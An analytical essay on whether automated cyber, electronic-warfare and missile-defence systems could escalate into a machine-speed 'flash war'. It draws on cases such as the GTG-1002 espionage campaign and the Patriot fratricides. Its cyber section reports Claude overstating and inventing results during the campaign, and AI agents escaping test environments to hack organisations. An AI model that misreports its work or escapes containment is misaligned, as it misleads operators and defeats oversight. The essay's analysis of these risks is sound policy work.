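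In an earlier DARPA contest, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, machines did attack each other. Without human help, seven systems examined programs, patched their flaws and, as Firstpost put it, found ways to attack rival machines. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the final, records 96 rounds between 16:00:45 and 01:13:17 UTC, or about 5 minutes 45 seconds per round. Someone who needed an hour to intervene would have missed ten rounds, although an operator already watching could have stepped in during the first.

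Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won. The organisers had included some notorious old flaws, and Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* reported that six of the seven machines patched the one that Slammer had exploited. Dotterrer and colleagues note, though, that the machines could handle only certain file formats and types of flaw, which the organisers had defined beforehand, and that their methods did not carry over to ordinary networks.

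This contest is probably the closest public example of automated opponents fighting in cyberspace, and its design left little room for escalation. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* describes a purpose-built network with no outside connection, so no machine could widen its attacks beyond its rivals. Playing in rounds also limited the pace. More importantly for real conflicts, every good patch removed a target. Repairing a flaw in response to an attack leaves the other side less to attack next time, which tends to push the gain below one.

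### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

AI now carries out much of the work in some real attacks, but people still approve the important steps. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its AI model, Claude, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and made several requests a second at its busiest.

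The whole operation moved far more slowly than that request rate suggests. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, from scanning a target to exploring its internal systems, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of databases, and a person took 5 to 20 minutes to approve what to steal. Removing the human approvals would have shortened each of these processes by 20 minutes at most.

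The operators also had good reason to check Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as when it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that the campaign needed custom software around the model and exploited existing weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. The account rests on Anthropic's own records, and PC Gamer reported in the headline of *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* that cybersecurity critics were sceptical. Dotterrer and colleagues call the attack "fully automated", which goes further than Anthropic did.

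The response was slower still. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign while it closed accounts and warned affected organisations. It describes no automated counterattack on the group. Such spying may cause a diplomatic quarrel, but it gives an automated defence little to do except shut the intruder out.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that criminals and state-backed hackers were increasingly letting AI orchestrate and execute large parts of their attacks (Reuters, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). Leading AI companies also disclosed that year that their own agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*, 2026).

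### How much armed forces delegate

The US Army already uses AI agents on its networks, but it has not let them take risks on their own authority. "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said at a conference in August 2026, according to DefenseScoop. The command has 17 "agentic mission elements" that help search the military's networks for intruders every day, and it uses other agents to play the attacker in tests. Task Force Lexington, a small team the command set up in April 2026, builds agents for particular jobs and trains them to the standard it expects of people.

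AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) quotes Eubank as saying that humans are "in and on the loop" when the command operates, defends and attacks. Being in the loop and being on the loop are very different levels of control, and Eubank did not specify which applies to which actions.

A 2026 Army wargame raised the possibility of looser rules for AI agents in wartime. Executives from 14 technology companies discussed a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an opponent's AI launches repeated cyber-attacks and keeps adapting them to the Army's defences. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the game as a seminar without a detailed simulation of the fighting, so the game could not show whether defensive agents would keep up. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary,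 suggested that the Army might accept more risk from agents in a conflict than in peacetime. He also wanted agents that would stop breaches themselves, whereas current tools mainly detect them. Eubank's staff began work on a "risk continuum", a scale for deciding how much an agent may do under different conditions.

The opponent in the wargame adapts to the defence, and an automated defence would adapt to the opponent, creating a closed loop that would quite possibly run at machine speed. But this loop need not escalate if the defending agents only block traffic and repair flaws. The attacker may try harder after each failure, but it suffers no damage that could trigger wider retaliation.

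In other statements from 2026, US officials promised human control while also seeking more automation. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, which directs military cyber operations, told Axios that the command "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". It was nonetheless testing different levels of human oversight, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, wrote in her testimony, *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (2026), that she expected AI to automate work in "lower risk areas". She also told Congress that a purely defensive posture was no longer enough.

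The White House's national cyber strategy of March 2026 commits to adopting agentic AI in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption" (quoted in Kraprayoon and Ee, *When AI runs the operations*). Disruption matters most here, because an opponent whose network is disrupted has a reason to retaliate. But the sentence does not give agents permission to choose a target or launch an attack. General Joshua Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, told the Senate that the strategy allowed "additional operational latitude" (Rudd 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). He was describing cyber operations in general, so his statement does not show that AI agents have more freedom to act on their own.

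Outsiders mostly have to infer other governments' rules from their operations. GTG-1002's operators kept people at the main approval points, but one espionage campaign is weak evidence of what China's armed forces would allow in a war. CrowdStrike reports that Fancy Bear, a group it links to Russia, used AI-enabled malware to automate reconnaissance and document collection, but this was also espionage.

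The competitive pressure to delegate that Robert Work foresaw could grow quickly in cyberspace. The article in The Cipher Brief argues that a side that reviews every step may lose before it can respond. It does not favour full autonomy everywhere, and would treat reversible actions differently from irreversible ones. This distinction is useful for cyber defence because an operator can undo a mistaken block once someone notices it, but not a counterattack that has wiped another country's computers.

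### Automated hacking back

Automated retaliation, or "hacking back", could turn a fast defence into a flash war. The best-known plan for it is MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that former contractor Edward Snowden described to Wired magazine in 2014. Its software would watch internet traffic for signs of a foreign cyber-attack and block the attack from entering the country. According to the Wired passage reprinted in *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014), such blocking was already decades old, but MonsterMind would also have the new ability to fire back "with no human involvement".

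There is little evidence that MonsterMind ever did so. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, the Wired report described it as "in the works", and the NSA declined to discuss the specifics. It is not publicly known whether the agency finished the program or switched it on.

Snowden objected that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and that the United States might then fire back at a Russian hospital. Duck of Minerva's *Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine?*, a commentary from the time, found nothing morally or legally wrong with the automatic blocking and objected only to the automatic firing back.

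Suppose two hostile states each run such a program. A false alarm or a criminal's probe leads the first state's program to attack a computer in the second. The second state's program detects what looks like an unprovoked attack and retaliates, perhaps against more computers than the first one hit. The first program now detects a larger attack than the one it originally registered. If both programs follow rules that widen the response each time, like the automatic redlines in Defense One's scenario, nothing in the software will end the exchange until targets or bandwidth run out.

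The speed depends on the kind of counterattack. To flood an opponent with junk traffic, a program needs little more than an address and enough machines to send it, so the loop time could be a few seconds or less. But floods compete for bandwidth, as Slammer's copies did, and most of their effects end when the traffic stops. Lasting damage usually requires access to the opponent's machines and an exploit that works on them, so a counterattack that starts without either is likely to take much longer to do such damage. GTG-1002 needed hours for this stage even with an AI model doing most of the work, and most of its attempts failed.

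### Attribution, prepared access and legal authority

A state can get around this trade-off by gaining access in advance. Sutton told Congress that China was placing the means of disruption inside critical US infrastructure, and that the hacking groups Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon had persisted after they were discovered. An intruder may spend months getting into such a position, but could then do damage within seconds of receiving an order. This is the best argument that destructive retaliation could happen at machine speed.

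Prepared access is also scarce, and using it reveals it to the victim, who can then close it off. It could support a sudden attack and perhaps a few replies, but hardly the dozens of rounds it would take for a mild tendency to escalate to grow out of control. A government that has spent months getting inside a power grid also has good reason not to let a program use up that access on a false alarm.

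Purely defensive automation might still provoke an attack. If defensive agents began removing an opponent's hidden access during a crisis, the opponent might decide to use what remained before losing it. As long as people make that decision, it will take minutes or hours. The attack would come at machine speed only if the opponent had programmed its implants to act when a defender tried to remove them.

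Slow attribution delays retaliation only if the defender waits to identify the attacker. A program that fires at the apparent source does not wait, and it may hit an innocent third country. If that country has no automated retaliation, the loop stops there, and its government decides what to do at its own pace. If it also retaliates automatically, it joins the exchange. This could be worse than a contest between two states, since Smith's review of Richardson's model showed that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair is stable.

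The need for legal and political approval is a stronger limit on speed for now. Attacking another state's networks in peacetime is a political act, and a government that reserves the decision for senior officials needs hours or longer to make it. But a government can grant permission in advance, and it has more reason to do so once a war has begun. By then the opponent's identity is much clearer, much of the access is already in place, and commanders may accept risks that Pugh thought might be too high for peacetime. A runaway cyber exchange is therefore more plausible during a war than as the cause of one. Its damage might stay within computer networks, unless it reached systems that control weapons or warn of an attack.

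People who call cyberspace the most likely place for a flash war are right about its speed and that much of the necessary automation already exists. A flash war would also require both sides to have given their programs standing permission to retaliate, and no government is publicly known to have done so. This is less reassuring than a physical limit would be, because a state could add that permission through a software update, and its opponent might learn of it only when the first counterattack arrived.

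## Do jammers and radars already fight each other without people?

Jammers and radars already respond to each other automatically, because no person could choose a response in the time available. A radar may send a thousand pulses a second, and a jammer can respond to one within about a microsecond. People decide when to switch these systems on and what they may do, but programs handle each pulse. Both sides in electronic warfare therefore already let programs act against an opponent without a person approving each action, which doesn't seem to be the case in cyber operations. Jamming does more limited damage, though, since it mostly deprives the opponent of information.

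A radar sends out a short pulse of radio energy and times the echo to measure the distance to an object. Radio waves travel about 300,000 km a second, so the echo from an aircraft 150 km away returns after one millisecond. A radar jammer tries to confuse the returning echo, while a radio jammer tries to overpower a transmission between two other parties (Haigh 2026, *Cognitive RF Systems*).

A radar jammer can be much weaker than the radar it opposes. The radar's pulse spreads out and weakens on its way to the aircraft, and the echo weakens again on its way back, but the signal from the aircraft's jammer travels only one way. At twice the distance, the echo is 16 times weaker and the jamming only four times weaker. As the aircraft approaches, the echo grows faster than the jamming, and at some distance the radar detects the aircraft despite the jammer.

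### One exchange, pulse by pulse

Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, simulated a radar facing a jammer 100 km away. With their settings, one exchange takes a thousandth of a second:

1. The radar sends a pulse lasting 12 microseconds. It consists of four sub-pulses, and each can use a different frequency.
2. The pulse reaches the target after 0.33 milliseconds, and part of it bounces back. The jammer picks up the pulse and starts transmitting on the frequencies it has chosen.
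3. The echo and the jamming reach the radar after 0.67 milliseconds. The radar works out which frequencies the jammer used and how badly they hid the echo.
4. After one millisecond the radar sends its next pulse, on frequencies it expects the jammer to miss. The jammer receives this pulse and responds again.

Two-thirds of that millisecond is travel time, which faster computers cannot shorten.

A real jammer also has to classify the pulse, usually by comparing it with a library of known radars, before it can choose between masking the echo and faking one. It masks the echo by transmitting noise on the radar's frequency, and fakes one with a digital radio-frequency memory, which records the incoming pulse and plays it back with changes. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) traces this technology to the 1990s and describes the copies as nearly perfect. The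 device can start before the pulse has finished. According to *AWSPNet* (2025), it detects the pulse's leading edge, stores a slice of the signal, alters it and sends it back, and continues until the pulse ends.

A delayed copy of the radar's pulse appears on the radar as a more distant aircraft, and each microsecond of delay adds 150 metres to its apparent distance. A jammer that sends several copies with different delays can fill the screen with false aircraft.

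In published hardware tests, jammers and similar devices react to a radar signal in about a microsecond. The Norwegian defence research institute FFI built a jammer from a software-defined radio, a general-purpose radio controlled by a program. FFI's *Performance of a low-latency repeater jammer implemented on an SDR* reports that the jammer's fastest reaction took 1.48 microseconds, although more complex jamming would take longer. *A Four-Branch Radar Target Simulator with Fractional Delay on a PlutoSDR* (2026) describes a test instrument that similarly returns a radar's signal as if it had bounced off a target. The hardware's delay shifted the false target by 62.1 or 197.7 metres, depending on the mode, which corresponds to about 0.4 or 1.3 microseconds.

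Radars respond by changing frequency, and some now do so within a single pulse because, as Liu and colleagues note, modern jammers can identify a frequency within tens of nanoseconds. In one of their examples, the radar's four sub-pulses used 6, 14, 14 and 22 MHz above a base frequency, while the jammer transmitted on 6, 6, 14 and 14. The jammer matched only the first and third sub-pulses, and the echo was about one and a half times as strong as the noise and jamming combined.

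Jammers are not always fast enough to hit their targets. FFI's jammer worked better than broad noise against a radio that changed frequency 10,000 times a second, but only when the signals had no distance to cover. Such a radio spends 100 microseconds on each frequency, and a radio wave covers 30 km in that time. If the path through the jammer is more than 30 km longer than the direct path, the jamming arrives after the radio has changed frequency. In *When the UE Turns Adversary* (2026), a jammer built to attack 5G phone networks took nearly three milliseconds to retune in one configuration and consistently missed its target transmission.

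A jammer also has trouble receiving signals while it transmits. The design in *Cognitive Non-Coherent Jamming Techniques for Frequency Selective Attacks* (Rosamilia, Aubry and colleagues, 2025) stops jamming from time to time to listen. Each burst of jamming has to last at least as long as it takes to listen and compute the next signal. Shorter bursts let the jammer adapt faster, but their noise hides the echo less well.

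### Signals missing from the library

A jammer's library works only for radar signals that someone has recorded before. DARPA explains that an airborne jammer must first identify the radar, then use the countermeasure that engineers prepared for that type. Modern radars can change their signals through software, and armed forces keep some modes secret for war, so an opponent's library is likely to be least complete on the first day of fighting.

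Cognitive electronic warfare is the attempt to build systems that work out their own responses to unfamiliar signals. Haigh, a consultant who helped to pioneer the field, argues that in radio "surprise is normal", and that these systems have to observe and decide within milliseconds or less. A single transceiver can have over a thousand adjustable settings, far too many for a person to tune during a fight. The system may also have to learn from one observation, since an unfamiliar radar could guide a missile to the aircraft before a second observation is possible. Haigh describes a range of abilities, from looking up stored responses, to adapting to changed conditions, to learning during a mission.

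DARPA tried to build such systems in the 2010s. It invited proposals for its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme (ARC) in July 2012, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012). ARC was meant to pick out an unknown radar signal from the others, work out what threat it posed, and create and transmit a countermeasure. It would then judge from the radar's behaviour whether the countermeasure had worked. This would make the exchange a contest, because the jammer's next move would depend on how the radar reacted to the previous one.

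A sister programme, described in DARPA's *BLADE* (Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare), applied the same idea to radio communications, where specialists had been devising countermeasures by hand in laboratories. DARPA lists BLADE as complete. ARC was still under development in November 2016, when BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016) announced another $13.3 million for it. The public descriptions explain the purpose of both programmes but include little about how well the results worked.

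Public tests from 2026 are more modest than ARC's goals. Trevithick (2026), in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, reports that in a flight test, an AI model on an F-35 fighter identified radars that were ambiguous to the aircraft's existing system. The model showed its answer to the pilot, who still decided what to do. After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new signals and retrain the model within minutes, then loaded it for the next flight. Trevithick says a "holy grail" of the field would be a system that could do all of this by itself in the air and also choose the best response. Raytheon has tested an AI-assisted radar warning receiver on an F-16, but it only analyses signals so far. EurAsian Times' *U.S. Tests World's 1st AI-Powered Radiation Warning Receiver* reports that the company wants later versions to counter signals as well.

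L3Harris (2026), which makes electronic warfare equipment, announced that in a July 2026 test, drones had detected, analysed and responded to radio threats on a test range without human intervention. In the response it described, the drones that followed were sent by a safer route. Nothing in the announcement suggests that an opposing system was adapting to the drones at the same time, and the company has an interest in presenting the test as a breakthrough.

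Some of the caution is deliberate. Haigh complained at an industry event that too many people say they will never let AI make decisions in the field, even though unfamiliar signals can be "lethal in sub-minute time frames" (Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*).

Jammers and radars therefore routinely respond to each other automatically when both sides use responses that engineers prepared in advance. There is much less public evidence of systems that invent new responses in combat. Armed forces keep records of real engagements secret, so *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) had to use simulated jamming signals.

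### When a radar and a jammer both learn

Researchers have simulated what happens when one or both sides learn from the exchange. Liu and colleagues let the radar learn while the jammer followed fixed rules. In one set of runs, the jammer favoured the two frequencies the radar had used most in its last two pulses. The radar's aim was to receive echoes that stood out from the jamming and background noise. It could choose one of three frequencies for each of four sub-pulses, which gave it 81 possible combinations.

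Their best algorithm built a model of the jammer's habits. The researchers counted how many pulses it needed before the echo was consistently twice as strong as the noise and jamming combined, averaged over 1,000 trials. For comparison they used a deep Q-network, a common method that learns by trial and error which actions pay off. At 1,000 pulses a second, the pulse counts convert into these times:

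| Jammer's behaviour | Algorithm that models the jammer | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix of frequencies throughout | 8 pulses (8 milliseconds) | 40,000 pulses (40 seconds) |
| Fixed response to recent pulses | 1,200 pulses (1.2 seconds) | 200,000 pulses (about 3 minutes) |
| Partly random response to recent pulses | 2,200 pulses (2.2 seconds) | 1.2 million pulses (20 minutes) |

A radar could thus learn a simple jammer's behavior in about the time a person needs to notice that something has changed. But the speed depends heavily on the algorithm, and a deep Q-network that needs 20 minutes might finish learning after the aircraft has left. The simulation also left out the hardest problem, a jammer that changes its behavior once the radar has learned it.

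In *Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Anti-jamming Game of Frequency Agile Radar*, Li, Han and colleagues (2022) let both sides learn. (Pu and Liu also worked on this study, so the two studies are not independent.) Each game lasted four pulses. For each pulse, the radar picked frequencies for three sub-pulses. The jammer could transmit on one frequency, spread noise across the whole band, or listen to the first sub-pulse and then jam whatever frequency it heard. The target reflected one frequency 15 times as strongly as another, so the radar had a reason to prefer the stronger frequency and the jammer had a reason to target it.

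The payoff was the probability that the radar would detect the target. The game was zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gained, the other lost. Even this small game has about 330 million possible sequences of moves:

27⁴ × 5⁴ ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸.

The radar can choose from 27 frequency combinations in each pulse, and the jammer has 5 options.

Whether play settled depended on how the two sides learned. When both used counterfactual regret minimisation, which has also worked in poker, they approached a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing its strategy alone. The method repeatedly compares each move with the alternatives and shifts towards those that would have done better. At equilibrium, both sides may still vary their frequencies at random, but the average result stays steady. When both used deep Q-networks, play did not always settle. Each network learns as if its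 surroundings were stable, while the opponent keeps changing them.

The jammer learned sensible tactics. When the radar kept one frequency for a whole pulse, the jammer mostly listened first and then jammed the frequency it detected. When the radar never repeated a frequency within a pulse, the jammer mostly spread noise across the band.

If the two sides never settle into stable strategies, that is less alarming here than in an arms race. They might keep changing frequencies in response to each other forever, but the probability of detection always stays between zero and one. The model therefore couldn't have produced a runaway escalation even if real systems were capable of it. It covers only tactics in a contest with fixed stakes, so its result can't show whether the stakes could rise.

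Both studies above used only software. *From Simulation to Semi-Physical Validation* let a radar and an intelligent jammer evolve together, then tested the method with some real equipment. It also notes that many studies still give the jammer a fixed strategy, as Liu and colleagues did.

### The slower contest between engineers

When an automatic response stops working, people have to find a new one, which takes far longer. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, F-35s patrolling NATO's eastern flank failed to recognise an SA-20, a Russian air defence system, although intelligence had already located it. A US Air Force colonel thought the system might have been using a mode reserved for war. As Trevithick recounts, the aircraft flagged the unknown signal, specialists updated the data, and NATO aircraft could then identify the system.

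Analyzing an unfamiliar radar signal on the ground can take days or even months, according to EurAsian Times. Since at least 2024, Lockheed Martin has been working to cut the time for urgent updates to Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for ships, "from months to days, and eventually hours". In the 2026 test on the F-35, retraining the model took a few minutes, but nobody has said how long it took to get the data off the aircraft and the new model back on. RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* finds that new threats require much faster updates than the US reprogramming system was designed to provide.

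The contest over drones' radio links in Ukraine mostly runs at this slower pace. One side's engineers find a frequency that the other side isn't jamming, and the other side's engineers build or adjust a jammer to cover it. Changes to frequencies, software and antennas take days to months. This is a closed loop too, but people make the changes and have plenty of time to reconsider them. Jamming is also a strong reason to build drones that can fly without a link.

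In the slow contest, engineers create the responses that machines then use thousands of times a second in the fast one. If cognitive systems learn to create responses in flight, the two contests will partly merge, and a commander could no longer know in advance everything the equipment might transmit.

### How far an exchange can grow

Electronic warfare is the clearest candidate for a closed loop between opponents, and it easily meets the first three of the five conditions for a runaway exchange. Both sides respond automatically, each side's change of signal prompts the other to change its own, and a one-millisecond loop could run a thousand times in the second an alert person needs to react.

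At that speed, even a slight tendency to escalate would quickly hit a physical limit. Suppose a jammer starts at one watt and raises its power by 10% in every loop. After 73 loops, or 73 milliseconds, it reaches a kilowatt, the power of the jammer that Liu and colleagues simulated. Without a limit, its power would exceed the sun's total output in about 0.65 seconds. A real transmitter reaches its maximum long before that, so the exchange can continue at full power, but the power cannot keep rising.

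Bandwidth and geometry also impose limits. A jammer that spreads its power over ten times as many frequencies has a tenth as much for each. It also risks jamming its own side, so the design by Rosamilia and colleagues leaves gaps in the noise for friendly radars and radios. Signals weaken with distance, and hills and the Earth's curve block many of them. An exchange could still spread if one jammer's activity led others to switch on, but it would stop spreading once every transmitter within reach had joined in.

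In many cases the gain probably doesn't exceed one. The usual answer to jamming is to change frequency, which replaces one signal with another of about the same strength. Disrupting a radio link more heavily can also hurt the jammer. In the model in *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026), it makes the jammer more likely to be detected, after which the radio moves to another channel and the jammer has to spend time searching for it. The rules real military jammers follow are secret, though, and some jammers may well be programmed to respond to resistance with more power.

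Even at full power, jamming usually destroys nothing, and a jammed radar works again once the jamming stops. A missile strike can't be undone, so on this view an automatic contest between a radar and a jammer is about the safest kind of flash war.

The opposing view is that losing information is dangerous in a crisis. Air forces often jam radars just before they attack, so commanders whose screens go blank have reason to think that missiles are on the way. If a false alarm set off two automated systems on a tense border, both sides could be blind within a tenth of a second, and each might believe that the other had started it. In 1983 Petrov had a reason to doubt the warning he received, because it showed suspiciously few missiles. He would not have had that evidence if his screen had been blank.

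Fred Iklé, who later became the Pentagon's policy chief, wrote in 1973 that time "is the best healer of mistakes" because it lets people double-check, as quoted in the Center for Public Integrity's *Scary Fast*. Jamming can make that time much less useful, since a commander who has ten minutes to decide but no working radar has little to check.

This objection is persuasive for radars that warn of a major attack and for the links that leaders use to talk to their forces or to each other. It is weaker for one aircraft hiding from one radar during a war, when both sides expect jamming. In either case, the exchange between the machines has stopped growing by the time people notice it. Whether it leads to violence then depends on what frightened people decide over the next few minutes, unless they have already allowed a weapon to fire automatically when its sensors stop working.

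## Does automated missile defence interact with the attacker, or only react?

Automated missile defence mostly just reacts. It can detect a missile and launch an interceptor before anyone approves the shot, but attackers don't normally set weapons to fire when an interceptor launches. The exchange ends when the interceptor destroys the missile or the missile gets through. Unlike jammers, these defences fire lethal weapons, and their automatic modes have killed friendly aircrew. But a runaway exchange would also require the attacker's machines to respond automatically to an interceptor launch, which could happen only in a few unusual cases.

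### How much warning a ship gets

Anti-ship missiles often fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar for most of their flight. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so a radar sees a little past the visible horizon. Engineers usually allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, about 8,500 km instead of 6,371. For an antenna at height *h*, the distance to the radar horizon is then

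d = √(2 × 8,500 km × h).

A radar 20 m above the sea has a horizon 18.4 km away, and a missile flying at 5 m has one 9.2 km away. The radar can first detect the missile when the two horizons meet, at a distance of about 28 km. The missile covers that distance in about 90 seconds at 300 m/s, slightly below the speed of sound, and in about 28 seconds at 1,000 m/s.

The crew can't spend all of this time deciding, because the interceptor has to fly out and meet the missile. Suppose that the interceptor averages 1,000 m/s and that the radar detects the missile as soon as it comes over the horizon. The distance from the ship at which they meet then depends on how long the crew waits before launching:

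| Delay before launch | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 km | 14 km |
| 10 seconds | 19 km | 9 km |
| 20 seconds | 17 km | 4 km |
| 30 seconds | 14 km | The missile has already hit |

A crew facing one slow missile has time to approve a shot, and even to fire again if it misses. If an interceptor misses 14 km out, the missile needs another 48 seconds to reach the ship. Against a fast missile, a crew that waits 20 seconds probably gets only one shot. Several fast missiles arriving together would leave the crew a few seconds for each.

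The warning time also depends on where the radar is. A radar on an aircraft flying at 8 km could in principle detect the same low missile from about 380 km away, which would give the ship 21 minutes at the slower speed. The radar would have to be powerful enough and able to tell the missile from the waves beneath it, and the aircraft would have to be in the right place.

In January 2024 a missile fired by the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, came within about one nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers that distance in about six seconds. That is long enough for a trained person to press a button, but hardly long enough to work out whether a new radar track is a missile or a friendly helicopter. Either someone must have decided that earlier, or the gun's software must decide it.

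### What an operator can still do

Crews usually decide before an attack how much a defence may do by itself. On ships with Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, they write rules defining which combinations of speed, height and direction count as a threat. Scharre describes four modes for these rules in *Army of None*. In three of them, including Auto SM despite its name, a person has to act before a missile leaves the ship. In the fourth, Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any tracked object that fits the rule unless someone stops it. The crew can also prevent any launch by turning a physical key.

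*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort an interceptor already in flight. Hawley, who worked on the system as an Army psychologist for most of 35 years, criticises the automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence what the software does next.

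One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There, Safeguard would have had little else to mistake for a missile, and a wasted shot would have mattered little in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. They began using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take part in each one.

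Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for missiles that have got past a ship's other defences, leaves even less room for human judgement. In automatic operation it searches, tracks and fires by itself, and corrects its aim by tracking its own shells. The crew can order it to hold fire, or use a manual mode in which a person gives the command to shoot. It fires about 75 rounds a second, so a full magazine of some 1,550 lasts around 20 seconds.

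In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of metal foil that confuse radars, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a friendly frigate, USS Jarrett, treated the chaff as a target and fired, and four rounds struck the Missouri. One ship's defence had set off another's, but it went no further because the Missouri had no system that would automatically shoot back at the Jarrett.

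Vehicle protection systems have the shortest engagements. Trophy, an Israeli system that also protects some US tanks, uses small radars to detect an incoming rocket or missile, calculates whether it will hit, and if so fires a burst of metal pellets at it. A rocket-propelled grenade launched from 100 m away arrives in about a third of a second, so nobody can approve or stop an individual shot. Scharre's point that a stop button protects against slow weapons but not fast ones applies here. A person on the loop of Trophy or Phalanx mostly controls when the system is on. For example, a crew can switch Trophy off when its own infantry are standing close by.

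### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's automatic mode operated in much more crowded airspace during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 60 Patriot units, 22 of them from allied countries. In 30 days, they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. The board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

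The British aircraft that Hammond and colleagues described was a Tornado returning to Kuwait when a Patriot battery shot it down on 23 March. The software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules allowed Patriot crews to shoot at such missiles in self-defence, although the coalition had not assigned them to defend against aircraft.

The Tornado's equipment may have contributed. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, the British eventually blamed a fault in the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" system. This system answers a coded radio query to show which side an aircraft is on. The Defense Science Board found that the coded version of the system had performed very poorly throughout the campaign, as it had in many earlier exercises.

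After this loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had Patriot units put their launchers on standby, which stopped missiles from leaving but left the software in automatic mode. Hawley describes how this arrangement failed on 2 April:

1. Radio interference between radars created a track that looked like a ballistic missile. No such missile existed.
2. The officer directing several batteries from battalion headquarters wanted to be prepared and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
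3. The batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
4. The interceptor switched on its own radar seeker as it neared the supposed target. It found no missile there, but it did find a US Navy F/A-18, and destroyed it. The pilot died.

The officer whose order led to the launch did not mean to authorise one, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the failure to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. He also doubted they knew they were shooting at an aircraft.

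Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the campaign. Nine were against missiles and two, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

That share sounds like the record of a very bad classifier, yet two errors in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. By this crude measure the system was right about 99.995% of the time. Friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles, so even a tiny error rate produced a large share of wrong shots. With nine real missiles, the system would have had to make no more than one error in about 450,000 sorties to keep the expected share below 1%. (Many of the aircraft never came near a Patriot, so its error rate for those that did was higher. On the other hand, several batteries could observe the same aircraft, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations in the millions.)

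These errors were harder to catch because the batteries were isolated, leaving operators with little to check their screens against. The board found that radars on ships and aircraft often couldn't share their data or match it to Patriot's tracks. In some cases, even the link to battalion headquarters was weak.

In an earlier report, Hawley puts more of the blame on how the Army had prepared its crews. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training hardly covered this. Patriot units taught people to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". Inexperienced soldiers often held the key positions, and investigators criticised their training as rote drill. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, described watching the system as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

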